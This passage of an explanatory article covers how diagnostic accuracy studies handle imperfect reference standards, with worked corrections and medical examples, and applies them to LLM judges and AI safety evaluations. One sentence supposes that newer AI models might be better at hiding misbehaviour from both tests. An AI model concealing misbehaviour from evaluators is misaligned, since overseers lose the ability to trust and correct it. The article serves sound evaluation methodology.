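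Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company shared somewhat more errors, and accurate models shared more errors even across companies. When one model's answers were used as the answer key for the others, models weaker than that model scored too high, especially those from the same company, because the key marked shared mistakes as correct. Stronger models scored too low. These were exam questions, so the overlap may differ when models judge safety.

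### Correcting for known error rates

If researchers know how often the reference standard errs, and the errors are independent, they can run the formulas backwards. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, tested a correction published by Staquet and colleagues. In the notation of the table, with N cases in all,

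corrected sensitivity = [(a + b) × Sp_R − b] / [(a + c) − N(1 − Sp_R)]

corrected specificity = [(c + d) × Se_R − c] / [N × Se_R − (a + c)].

For the 10% group, the corrected sensitivity is (180 × 0.9 − 99) / (170 − 100) = 63/70, or 90%, which is the true value.

Correcting for errors in the reference standard can change measured accuracy a lot. In a study of 261 patients with HIV, cytology had an apparent sensitivity of 65% for high-grade anal lesions when compared against biopsy. Earlier work had estimated the sensitivity of biopsy at 74% and its specificity at 91%. With those figures, the Staquet correction raises the sensitivity of cytology to 89%.

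The same comparison included a correction attributed to Hermann Brenner, which lowered the figure to 50%. Sherwin believes that this is a misreading and that Brenner's equations describe the apparent values, not the true ones. The algebra supports him, because the supposed correction is the apparent-sensitivity formula given above. Applying it to figures that the reference standard has already distorted distorts them a second time. In the 10% group it would turn 48% into 34%.

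One weakness of the Staquet method is that it treats the reference standard's error rates as known. In one of Sherwin's examples, a test has an apparent sensitivity of 76% and specificity of 80%. If the reference standard has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, the test's corrected values are 91% and 86%. If the reference standard's values are 75% and 90% instead, the corrected values are 85% and 100%. Without Sherwin's rounding, that corrected specificity is 101.5%, which is impossible.

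Impossible results are most likely at extreme prevalence. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found that they could occur when prevalence was below 10% or above 90%. When few cases are positive, the denominator of the corrected sensitivity is a small difference between two larger numbers, and chance variation can make it zero or negative. This is a practical obstacle for safety evaluations, many of which look for rare conditions.

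The correction also failed in their simulations when the index test and the reference standard shared errors. In the 50% group above, adding covariances of just 0.02 makes the method give 96% for both sensitivity and specificity, when the true values are 90%. A reader could not tell from the estimates alone that they are too high.

### Composite reference standards

Researchers who don't trust any single reference standard often combine several, using a rule such as counting a case as positive if any one of them is positive. For tuberculosis of the lymph nodes, the usual reference standard is bacterial culture, but affected nodes often contain too few bacteria to grow. Composite standards add other evidence, such as tissue examination, symptoms or response to treatment.

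*Diagnostic Accuracy of the Xpert MTB/RIF Assay for Lymph Node Tuberculosis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies of Xpert, an automated test for the tuberculosis bacterium's DNA, separately for each of the two reference standards.

| Reference standard | Studies | Sensitivity of Xpert (95% interval) | Specificity of Xpert (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 21 | 84% (77–90%) | 91% (78–96%) |
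| Composite | 15 | 79% (69–86%) | 98% (94–99%) |

If Xpert detects a real infection that fails to grow in culture, the result counts as a false positive against the culture standard, so Xpert's specificity looks too low. If a composite standard classifies someone with another disease as having tuberculosis, Xpert's correct negative counts as a miss, so its sensitivity looks too low. The intervals overlap and the studies varied a lot, so chance and differences between patients may explain part of the gap. But the differences are in the directions these errors would produce, and an earlier meta-analysis found the same pattern. The effect on specificity may be larger still in spinal tuberculosis, for which *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* reports a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of only 62% against culture alone.

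The accuracy of a composite reference standard depends on its rule for combining test results. MacLean, Kohli and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian latent class analysis produced diagnostic accuracy estimates that were more interpretable*, reanalysed about 300 cases of suspected lymph node tuberculosis from a New Delhi hospital. Each patient had four tests: culture, Xpert, microscopy and tissue examination. The researchers estimated how well composites would identify tuberculosis if they required different numbers of positive results.

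| Positive tests required | Sensitivity of the composite | Specificity of the composite |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 99.8% | 83.9% |
| At least 2 | 97.1% | 99.6% |
| At least 3 | 81.8% | 100% |
| All 4 | 26.4% | 100% |

Requiring two positives works well here, but that can only be known after estimating the accuracy of the component tests. These composites also include Xpert, so they can't be used to measure Xpert's accuracy independently. One study in the 2019 meta-analysis had the same flaw. A more recent review, *Diagnostic accuracy of low-complexity, manual nucleic acid amplification tests*, allowed composites to use other DNA tests but not the one under evaluation.

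A panel of LLM judges is also a composite reference standard. Counting a reply as unsafe if any judge flags it accumulates the judges' false alarms, while requiring every judge to flag it accumulates their misses. A majority vote cancels errors only to the extent that the judges err independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine carried as much information as about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Using judges from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found them about as correlated as judges from the same company, although Kim and colleagues found a small provider effect.

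### Latent class models

Latent class models treat the true state as unobserved and estimate it together with the accuracy of every test. The classic version, from *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980) by Siu Hui and Stephen Walter, applies two imperfect tests to two groups with different prevalence. The model has six unknowns: the prevalence in each group, and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. The two test results sort each group's cases into four cells. The proportions in those cells must add up to 100%, so only three are independent, and the two groups together supply six, as many as there are unknowns.

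From only the two columns of counts in this section's first table, the method recovers the prevalences of 10% and 50%, the evaluation's sensitivity and specificity of 90% and 90%, and the reference standard's of 80% and 90%. The equations have one other solution, in which "risky" and "safe" swap places and both tests are worse than chance. Researchers exclude it by assuming that the tests are better than chance.

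The method assumes that the two groups differ in prevalence, that the tests' errors are independent given the true state, and that each test is equally accurate in both groups. The last assumption may not hold for AI models. If the two groups were older and newer models, and the newer ones were better at hiding misbehaviour, both tests might miss a larger share of the misbehaving models in the newer group.

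With more tests, researchers can relax some of these assumptions. MacLean and colleagues expected patients with few bacteria to test negative on several tests at once, so they added a term for bacterial load. They also separated tuberculosis from the tissue changes that it and other diseases cause. They estimated a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 98.5% for Xpert, and 90% and 99% for culture. Both Xpert estimates are at least as high as those from either standard in the 2019 meta-analysis. This would be expected if culture and composite standards each understate one of the two measures, though the patients were different.

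There is no reference standard to check such estimates against. MacLean and colleagues looked at whether patients with a higher modelled probability of tuberculosis were treated more often. That is indirect evidence at best, since the doctors may have relied on the same tests that went into the model.

A latent class model also finds the classes that best explain the agreement among the tests, and these may not match the target condition. If three LLM judges all mark swearing as unsafe, the model's "unsafe" class may represent profanity instead. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows that, without assuming that errors are independent, the standard method doesn't give a single answer and the data can only narrow the truth to a range.

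### LLM judges against human labels

Researchers usually validate LLM judges against human labels. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four automatic judges with the majority verdict of human labellers on 596 responses to harmful prompts. The specificities below follow from the precision, recall and accuracy it reports.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's purpose-built classifier | 97% | 84% |
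| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 99% |

The last three are small open-weight models, and larger judges may do much better. But if the evaluation at the start of this section were validated against Phi-3.5-mini, its apparent sensitivity at 10% prevalence would be 39%, even if the two made errors independently.

Other judges err in the opposite direction. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguarding models that take audio input, checked its judge against humans on 500 responses. The judge caught 183 of 186 unsafe responses but also flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. In all 43, the model had refused and then explained the danger or suggested a legal alternative, and the judge apparently reacted to the topic. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, Grok, Gemini and Fanar all missed more violations than they wrongly reported. Fanar missed five to twenty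 violations for each false alarm, depending on the prompt. Accuracy also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found LLM judges better at recognising violent content than unsafe financial advice.

A single agreement rate does not show any of this. The judge in *MHSafeEval* (2026), which covers mental-health conversations, agreed with human annotators in 78% to 87% of cases. Its Cohen's kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The gap is probably because most of the conversations were harmful, which inflates raw agreement just as it inflates overall accuracy.

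### Correcting a judge's count

Evaluators often want to know only how common unsafe responses are. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction for this in 1978:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of a model's responses as unsafe. The corrected rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. At that rate, the judge would correctly flag 7.5% of all responses (80% of the unsafe 9.3%) and wrongly flag 4.5% (5% of the rest), which add up to the observed 12%. This judge overstates the rate when fewer than 20% of responses are unsafe and understates it when more are. If half were unsafe, it would flag only 42.5%.

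*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to LLM judges and gives a confidence interval that includes uncertainty about the judge's error rates. If the 12% came from 1,000 responses, and the error rates from 100 unsafe and 100 safe responses labelled by humans, the 95% interval would run from about 2% to 15%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, because it applies to every safe response and most responses are safe. The paper's rule for dividing the labelling budget gives nearly four safe examples for each unsafe one in this case.

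In an alternative called prediction-powered inference, humans label a random sample of the responses, and researchers subtract the judge's average overcount in that sample from its rate on the full set. If the judge's rate in the sample is 2.7 percentage points above the humans', a full-set rate of 12% becomes 9.3%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates than Rogan–Gladen. But it needs a labelled sample with the same share of unsafe responses as the full set, whereas Rogan–Gladen also works with a different share, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same.

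### Where the correction fails

That condition often fails when evaluators compare models. Suppose two models both give unsafe responses 9.3% of the time, but the second follows its refusals with the kind of explanation that misled the judge in *SARSteer*. If the judge's specificity falls to 86% for the second model, it will flag 20% of that model's responses. Correcting this figure with the judge's error rates on the first model leaves it at 20%, so the second model appears to give unsafe responses about twice as often as the first.

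*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an even worse case, in which two models were compared on biology questions. One model was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates increased that deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance. J was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's, so the correction magnified the mismatch. Estimating separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval more than 100 points wide. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels got the direction right but estimated the gap at about 15 points.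 Fiedler recommends reporting J for every model, and the difference in J for every comparison, before trusting any corrected figure.

The formula cannot correct the result of a judge that flags nothing. The observed rate is then zero, so the numerator is specificity − 1 and the corrected rate is zero or negative, whatever the true rate is. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe such a case from their company's food-ordering agent. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 test conversations, although human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge behind the gate noted a suspected bug in 125, but the company had set up the gate to respond only to crashes and a few fixed checks. The test conversations over-represented difficult orders, so the number of defects is a poor guide to ordinary use. Still, the case shows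 that the gate's verdict and the judge's notes were different reference standards, though both might have been called an "LLM judge".

The human labels are also imperfect. Lee and colleagues assume that the labellers agree or that some fixed procedure settles their disagreements. When Zhang and colleagues had two people label the same 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. They agreed on 90% of the conversations, with a kappa of 0.61, and in most of their disagreements one of them had missed a real defect. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters reviewed 240 responses to attacks, chosen partly because automatic judges disagreed about them. Even after the raters settled their differences, only 132 responses were clearly safe or clearly harmful. GPT-4o matched the human verdict on 78% of those. The comparison left out the other 108, where a judge's verdict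 would be hardest to check.

Errors in human labels distort a judge's measured accuracy, just as errors in any reference standard distort an evaluation's. The judge looks less accurate than it is if the humans' mistakes are independent of its own, and more accurate if they share mistakes, such as trusting a confident tone. If humans label only the responses that the judge flagged, verification bias distorts the measured accuracy further. Even with a random sample, the Rogan–Gladen correction can recover only the rate of unsafe responses that the humans would have reported. If 10% of responses are unsafe and the labellers have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, that rate is 10.8%, however many responses they label.

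## How diagnostic studies choose a reference standard

Correcting for known errors won't help if the reference standard accurately detects the wrong condition. To avoid this, medical researchers try to start from the decision the test will inform and work back to the condition the test should detect.

### Starting from the decision

CT colonography uses a scanner instead of a camera to look for growths (polyps) in the bowel. Its sensitivity is 93% for polyps at least 10 mm across, 86% for those at least 6 mm across, and as low as 45% when researchers count every polyp. *Target practice* (Lord, Staub and colleagues, 2011) argues that nobody can interpret such figures without deciding which polyps matter. A doctor uses the scan to decide whether to refer someone for a colonoscopy, and tiny polyps carry little risk of advanced disease. The 93% is therefore the useful figure, whereas the 45%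 includes missed polyps that no one would have acted on.

The evidence used to set the threshold for disease depends on the decision the test will inform. If the test is for deciding who needs further investigation, Lord and colleagues use studies of how patients with milder and more severe disease fare. If it is for choosing a treatment, they use trials of the treatment. For example, doctors commonly treat a narrowing of 50% or more in the carotid arteries of the neck as important because these patients have a higher risk of stroke. But in trials, surgery clearly did more good than harm only when the narrowing was between 70% and 99%. Doppler ultrasound has a sensitivity of 89% for that range and 36% for narrowing of 50–69%, so a surgeon might reasonably rely on it even though it would be poor at finding patients to monitor. Angiography could be the reference standard for both uses, with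 a different range of narrowing as the target condition.

A test can also look more useful than it is because it finds disease that doesn't matter. CT angiography detects more blood clots in the lungs than an older kind of scan, but some of the extra clots are small and of uncertain importance. Counting them all as successes may exaggerate the benefit to patients. One study of acute abdominal pain avoided this problem by using the need for treatment within 24 hours, whatever the cause, as its target condition instead of the usual diagnoses.

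The same rule helps AI evaluators choose whether to classify the bare model or the product with its safeguards. If an evaluation informs how closely a developer guards the model's weights, the target condition should be the capability of the bare model, because a thief could remove the safeguards. If it informs whether the public gets access, the target condition should concern the product the public would use. Cardiologists could decide where to draw the line by following patients with different degrees of narrowing and counting the strokes, but AI developers have no comparable record of harm from models above and below a capability threshold.

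Even in medicine, treatment thresholds can change. Lord and colleagues accept that they vary with patients' preferences, doctors' experience and the resources available, and that new treatments change them. They recommend reporting accuracy at several thresholds so that readers can pick the one that fits their decision. Many researchers had not done so. Only 12 of 24 colonography studies in one review gave enough data to calculate accuracy by polyp size, and 30 of 41 carotid studies in another gave no data for the standard 50–99% range.

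### What authors report and reviewers check

The STARD 2015 reporting checklist has 30 items. One of the items added in that edition is a statement of the test's intended use and clinical role, which Bossuyt and colleagues say helps readers interpret the accuracy figures. Other items listed in *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* cover which reference standard the researchers used and how they applied it, where they set the cut-offs, and how they handled missing results.

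Under STARD, researchers should also explain why they chose their reference standard if there were alternatives, but they often don't. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of studies evaluating the performance and operational characteristics of dual point-of-care tests for HIV and syphilis* found that every study described the methods of its reference standard, but the reasons for choosing it were poorly reported. Without those reasons, a reader could repeat a study and still not know whether it addressed the right question.

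Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the need for economic modelling when designing and reporting a diagnostic testing accuracy study*, also want authors to describe the test's role more specifically. A new test may replace an existing one, come before it so that fewer people need the existing test, or follow it to add information. Authors should also describe what happens to people who get a wrong result, including when someone would discover the mistake. In one evaluation of asthma tests, the researchers had to ask experts to guess how many years it would take to discover a wrong result.

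STARD is for authors, while reviewers who pool diagnostic studies use QUADAS to judge how far they can trust each study. The second version, reproduced in NICE's *Tools and resources*, has a "Reference standard" section where reviewers assess whether the standard is likely to classify the target condition correctly and whether the people interpreting it knew the result of the test under study.

The current version is *Quadas-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, February 2026). Its corresponding section is called "Target Condition". Before assessing any study, reviewers must now describe the ideal trial for answering their question, so that they can compare the real studies with it. They also judge each accuracy estimate separately, instead of making one judgement per study as in QUADAS-2. This matters if, for example, a paper reports one sensitivity against biopsy and another against a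 year of follow-up.

AI safety evaluations have no equivalent of these tools in general use. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends STARD to AI systems that diagnose patients, not to tests of the systems themselves.

### One test under several standards

The PHQ-9 is a depression questionnaire with nine questions, each scored from 0 to 3. Doctors commonly treat a total of 10 or more as a positive screen. The reference standard is a diagnostic interview, which can be semi-structured or fully structured. In a semi-structured interview, a clinician can ask follow-up questions and use judgement. In a fully structured one, the interviewer reads a script, so someone without clinical training can do it. The MINI is a fully structured interview designed to be quick.

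Brooke Levis, Andrea Benedetti and Brett Thombs (2019) obtained the original data on 17,357 participants for *Accuracy of Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) for screening to detect major depression* and analysed the studies separately by type of interview.

| Interview used as the reference standard | Studies | Participants | Sensitivity of a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
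| Semi-structured | 29 | 6,725 | 88% (83–92%) |
| Fully structured, except the MINI | 14 | 7,680 | 70% (59–80%) |
| MINI | 15 | 2,952 | 77% (68–83%) |

Specificity was about 85% in all three groups. So the questionnaire misses one depressed patient in eight or nearly one in three, depending on who conducts the interview and how. Zelalem Negeri and colleagues (2021) updated the analysis with data from 100 studies and found a sensitivity of 85% against semi-structured interviews. Across the possible cut-offs, sensitivity was still a median of 21 percentage points higher against semi-structured interviews than against fully structured ones.

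An earlier analysis by Levis and colleagues (2018) suggests why. They compared how often the interviews led to a diagnosis of major depression among people with similar PHQ-9 scores. Among people with high scores, the odds of a diagnosis were half as high with a fully structured interview as with a semi-structured one (95% interval 0.26 to 0.97). Among people with low scores, they were about three times as high (95% interval 0.98 to 10, which just includes no difference). Both differences make the questionnaire look less sensitive, because the fully structured interview diagnoses fewer of the people the questionnaire flags and more of the people it doesn't.

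When few patients have a condition, two reference standards can agree on nearly everyone and still give very different sensitivities for the same test. Suppose a semi-structured interview would diagnose depression in 120 of 1,000 patients. The PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, flags 106 of them and 132 of the other 880, so its sensitivity is 88% and its specificity is 85%. Now suppose a different interview gives the same diagnoses, except that it rules out depression in 20 of those 106 patients and diagnoses it in 20 whom both the first interview and the PHQ-9 had cleared. The interviews agree on 96% of patients and each diagnoses 120, but the PHQ-9's sensitivity falls to 72% (86/120) under the second interview, while its specificity falls only to 83%.

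Levis and colleagues compared different studies, so differences between the patients may explain part of the gap between the figures. If the gap does come from the interviews, the decision again determines which figure to use. A family doctor who uses the PHQ-9 to choose patients for a clinical assessment wants to know what the clinician would conclude. A semi-structured interview comes closer to that, so the figure from those interviews is more useful to the doctor.

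The evidence is much weaker for bone scintigraphy, a scan that some doctors use to confirm complex regional pain syndrome. The diagnosis depends on signs and symptoms, and the criteria have changed several times. *Usefulness of bone scintigraphy for the diagnosis of Complex Regional Pain Syndrome* (Wertli, Brunner and colleagues, 2017) estimated a sensitivity of 93% in studies that reported no diagnostic criteria, 81% with the older Kozin criteria, 61% with criteria from the International Association for the Study of Pain, and 54% with the Budapest criteria that guidelines now recommend. The 95% interval is 40% to 100% for the highest estimate and 5% to 100% for the lowest. Wertli and colleagues attribute the high sensitivity in many earlier studies mainly to the lack of a proper reference standard. They may be right, but the intervals are so wide that the whole pattern could be due to chance.

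Studies of the same test sometimes use reference standards that measure different events. Dentists look at panoramic X-rays before removing a wisdom tooth to see whether the operation might damage a nerve in the jaw. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Panoramic Radiographic Signs for Predicting Inferior Alveolar Nerve Injury* includes studies that checked the X-ray against a CT scan showing contact between the tooth and the nerve canal. Other studies in the review used whether the surgeon saw the nerve exposed, or tests of the patient's sensation after the operation. Contact on a CT scan is a sensible target condition for deciding who needs the CT scan, but a patient deciding whether to have the tooth out needs to know the risk of nerve injury.

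### Applying a standard unevenly

Even a good reference standard gives misleading results if researchers apply it to only some people. This often happens because the definitive test is expensive or unpleasant. As Xie and colleagues note, people who test negative in cancer screening often get no further investigation. The resulting error is called partial verification bias.

In a hypothetical study of 1,000 people, 100 are ill, and the test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Doctors check everyone who tests positive but only a random tenth of those who test negative.

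| | Ill | Well |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, all checked | 80 | 90 |
| Negative, checked | 2 | 81 |
| Negative, not checked | 18 | 729 |

Among the people checked, the test appears to detect 80 of the 82 who are ill, a sensitivity of 98%. It appears to clear only 81 of the 171 who are well, a specificity of 47%. Both figures are wrong because the unchecked group contains most of the missed cases and most of the correct negatives. Developers create the same problem if they investigate in depth only the AI models that were flagged.

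The doctors checked a random tenth of the negatives, so each person checked represents ten, and multiplying that row by ten estimates the true figures. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a general version of this correction in 1983. The correction is imprecise when few of the checked negatives are ill. If the sample had happened to include five missed cases instead of two, the corrected sensitivity would be 80/130, or 62%.

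The correction also depends on how the doctors choose whom to check. Suppose they still check 83 negatives but choose patients who look unwell, and find ten missed cases. Multiplying by ten gives 100 missed cases instead of the actual 20, and the corrected sensitivity is 44%. If the doctors check no negatives, they can still calculate what share of positive results are correct, here 80 of 170, but they cannot estimate sensitivity.

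Diagnostic studies often check everyone, but use different methods for positive and negative results. In mammography studies, researchers check positive readings with tissue samples and negative ones by following women for two years to see whether they are diagnosed with cancer, as Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli (2024) explain in *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*. This avoids biopsying thousands of healthy women, but the two methods may not identify the same cancers, which can produce differential verification bias. Suppose 100 women have tumours, 40 of them too slow-growing to be noticed within two years, and the test finds 80% of each kind. Biopsies confirm all 80 that the test finds, but follow-up reveals only the 12 faster-growing tumours among the 20 it misses. The apparent sensitivity is therefore 80/92, or 87%, instead of the true 80%.

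Requiring a tissue sample from every participant can cause a different problem, because it excludes people whom no one would send for a biopsy. Monti and colleagues give breast MRI as an example. The first reports, in the 1990s, included only the few cases that went on to biopsy. Findings that MRI had correctly identified as harmless mostly weren't biopsied, so MRI seemed to have low specificity, a reputation that lasted about two decades.

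A reviewer who concentrates on the accuracy of the reference standard can miss how it affects which cases a study includes. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Diffusion-Weighted MRI for Differentiating Benign and Malignant Thyroid Nodules* gave studies full credit for the standard's accuracy only if they relied solely on tissue examination, and rated one study at high risk of bias for using clinical follow-up in some cases. Tissue examination is more accurate than follow-up for any one nodule, but a study that uses only tissue examination may leave out many of the harmless nodules that a doctor would see in practice.

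This is a form of spectrum bias, in which the people in a study are easier or harder to classify than those who will take the test. EQUATOR Network's *21a. Participants with the target condition*, part of its guidance on STARD, explains that sensitivity is also often higher when more of the patients have advanced disease. If a test catches 95% of advanced cases and 50% of early ones, its sensitivity is 86% in a hospital where four-fifths of cases are advanced and 59% in a screening programme where four-fifths are early. Comparing very ill patients with healthy volunteers tends to inflate specificity as well as sensitivity, because healthy people produce fewer false alarms than people with other illnesses.

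Incorporation bias arises when the test's own result helps to decide who counts as ill. Some of the composite standards for tuberculosis had this flaw. If the reference standard counts everyone who tests positive as ill, the test cannot produce a false positive, so its specificity is 100% by construction. The test result may also influence the diagnosis informally. Wertli and colleagues suspect that some doctors had seen the bone scan before they made the diagnosis that the researchers then used to judge the scan.

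### When the new test may be better

When a test is better than its reference standard, some of its correct results are counted as errors. If Xpert detects tuberculosis that culture missed, for example, the result is counted as a false positive. Xie and colleagues describe another possible case, a urine test for pneumonia caused by the bacterium *Streptococcus pneumoniae*. The usual standard combines cultures of blood, sputum and other samples. A latent class analysis of 27 studies estimated that the urine test was more sensitive than this standard.

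In *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?* (2008), Paul Glasziou, Les Irwig and Jonathan Deeks proposed a more direct approach than latent class modelling. They would use a "fair umpire" to settle the cases where the new test and the old standard disagree. The umpire might be a third test, exposure to a known cause of the disease, the later course of the illness or the patient's response to treatment. It can be imperfect, but it must not be biased towards either one.

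In the previous section's first example of 1,000 models, the evaluation flagged 99 models that the reference standard did not, and 18 of them were truly risky. The reference standard flagged 89 that the evaluation did not, and 8 of them were truly risky. Suppose a third method detects 70% of risky models and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones, with errors unrelated to those of the other two. On average, it will flag 29% of the evaluation's 99 models and 24% of the reference standard's 89. The higher rate correctly suggests that the evaluation is right more often when the two disagree about flagging a model, even though the third method is less accurate than either of them.

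A difference of five percentage points between groups of this size could easily be due to chance. An infallible umpire would find 18% and 9%, which is still not quite a clear result. An umpire also can't correct errors that both methods share unless researchers apply it to some of the cases where the methods agree.

A fair reference standard may be harder to find than an accurate one. Another language model is a poor reference for comparing an LLM-graded evaluation with a panel of human experts if it makes the same mistakes as the evaluation's grader. What happens later is a more independent reference, provided nobody has acted on either result in the meantime.

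### Skin allergy in mice and people

Toxicologists have had to choose between an established test and the outcome it stands for. For years, regulators identified chemicals that cause an allergy after repeated skin contact by relying on the local lymph node assay. Technicians apply a chemical to the ears of mice and measure how fast cells multiply in the nearby lymph nodes. The OECD's Guideline 497 (2021) allows companies to use combinations of animal-free laboratory methods. One combination, called "2 out of 3", uses the majority result from three tests of whether the chemical binds to proteins, activates skin cells and activates immune cells.

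The OECD compared this approach with the mouse test and with data from people. It also compared the mouse test with the human data.

| Method | Criterion | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2 out of 3" | Mouse test, 134 chemicals | 82% | 85% |
| "2 out of 3" | Human data, 55 chemicals | 89% | 88% |
| Mouse test | Human data, 56 chemicals | 94% | 22% |

Judged only against the mouse test, the new approach looks like an imperfect substitute that misses nearly one sensitiser in five. Judged against human data, the mouse test catches slightly more of the chemicals that cause allergies in people than the new approach does, but it also wrongly flags most of the chemicals that don't. A method that copied the mouse test perfectly would have scored 100% on both measures when judged against that test, while repeating all of its false alarms.

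The human data are closer to what regulators care about, but there are fewer of them. They come largely from patch tests on volunteers, which researchers can't freely repeat with chemicals suspected of causing a lasting allergy. Very few of the chemicals were harmless, so the specificity estimates rest on small counts. The mouse test correctly classified two of nine harmless chemicals (22%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6–55%), and "2 out of 3" correctly classified seven of eight (88%, roughly 53–98%). This is reasonable evidence that the mouse test raises more false alarms than "2 out of 3", but not enough to say how many more.

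## How screening studies choose between early and final outcomes

Cancer screening is meant to prevent deaths, but a trial that counts deaths can take more than a decade, so researchers often judge a new test by an earlier outcome. In a screening trial, they randomly assign people to the new test or to usual care and follow everyone in both groups. This avoids verification bias, but they still have to choose which outcome to count.

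### Five outcomes

The earliest outcome is the number of cancers that screening detects. The next is the number of interval cancers, which screening missed or came too early to find and doctors diagnose before the next screening. The later outcomes are, in order, late-stage cancers, deaths from the cancer, and deaths from any cause. Counting deaths from any cause also includes deaths caused by treatment, and it doesn't require anyone to judge why a patient died.

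The number of people needed in each group is roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that have the outcome. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The table applies it to a breast-screening trial with invented but plausible rates.

| Outcome | Wait | Rate per 1,000 with usual care | Rate per 1,000 with the new test | Women needed per group |
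|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | Weeks | 5 | 6 | 86,000 |
| Interval cancers | 2 years | 2 | 1.6 | 176,000 |
| Late-stage cancers | 5 years | 1.5 | 1.2 | 235,000 |
| Deaths from breast cancer | 10 years | 3 | 2.4 | 117,000 |
| Deaths from any cause | 10 years | 60 | 59.4 | 2.4 million |

Detecting a 20% fall in a rare outcome takes about 350 cases in the usual-care group, however rare it is. In this example, a trial that measures breast cancer deaths needs fewer women than one that measures interval cancers only because it counts deaths over ten years. By then, hospitals may have replaced the test. A trial that measures deaths from any cause needs millions of women because preventing a fifth of breast cancer deaths lowers total deaths by only 1%.

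### Overdiagnosis

A test that detects more cancers doesn't necessarily prevent more deaths. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and finding one of these is called overdiagnosis. The patient gets surgery or drugs for a harmless tumour, but if the trial's outcome is the number of cancers detected, the case still counts as a success.

In South Korea, many adults added a thyroid ultrasound to their routine cancer screening. Thyroid cancer diagnoses rose 15-fold between 1993 and 2011, but deaths from the disease barely changed, as Ahn, Kim and Welch reported in *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (2014).

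Overdiagnosis also makes survival rates look better. If 40 of 50 patients survive for five years, the rate is 80%. If screening also finds ten people with harmless tumours, the rate becomes 50 of 60, or 83%, although the same ten patients die. AI red-teamers could make a similar mistake if they counted it as progress to find failures that no user would ever have encountered.

### Mammograms and a blood test

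The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI-supported mammography on 105,915 women. In one group, software decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them look for tumours. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. According to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*, early results showed that the software reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44% and increased cancer detection by 29%, without increasing false positives.

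*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the trial's primary outcome, the rate of interval cancers. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cases against 93. The trial was designed to show that AI didn't raise the rate by 20% or more, a non-inferiority margin given in the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. It met that margin narrowly, since the counts are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. ICT&health calls the result a 12% reduction, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

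Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the trial also found a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers. The published figures imply that screening detected about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. If the software had found those 76 extra cancers but prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 338/431, or 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement would therefore have appeared even if every extra cancer had been harmless.

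The extra cancers found in the AI group probably weren't all harmless. The next round of screening might have found some of them, perhaps at a later stage. AJMC (2026) notes that the trial covered only one round in one country. A second round should find fewer cancers in the AI group if the software was catching them early, but show little or no drop if it was mostly overdiagnosing.

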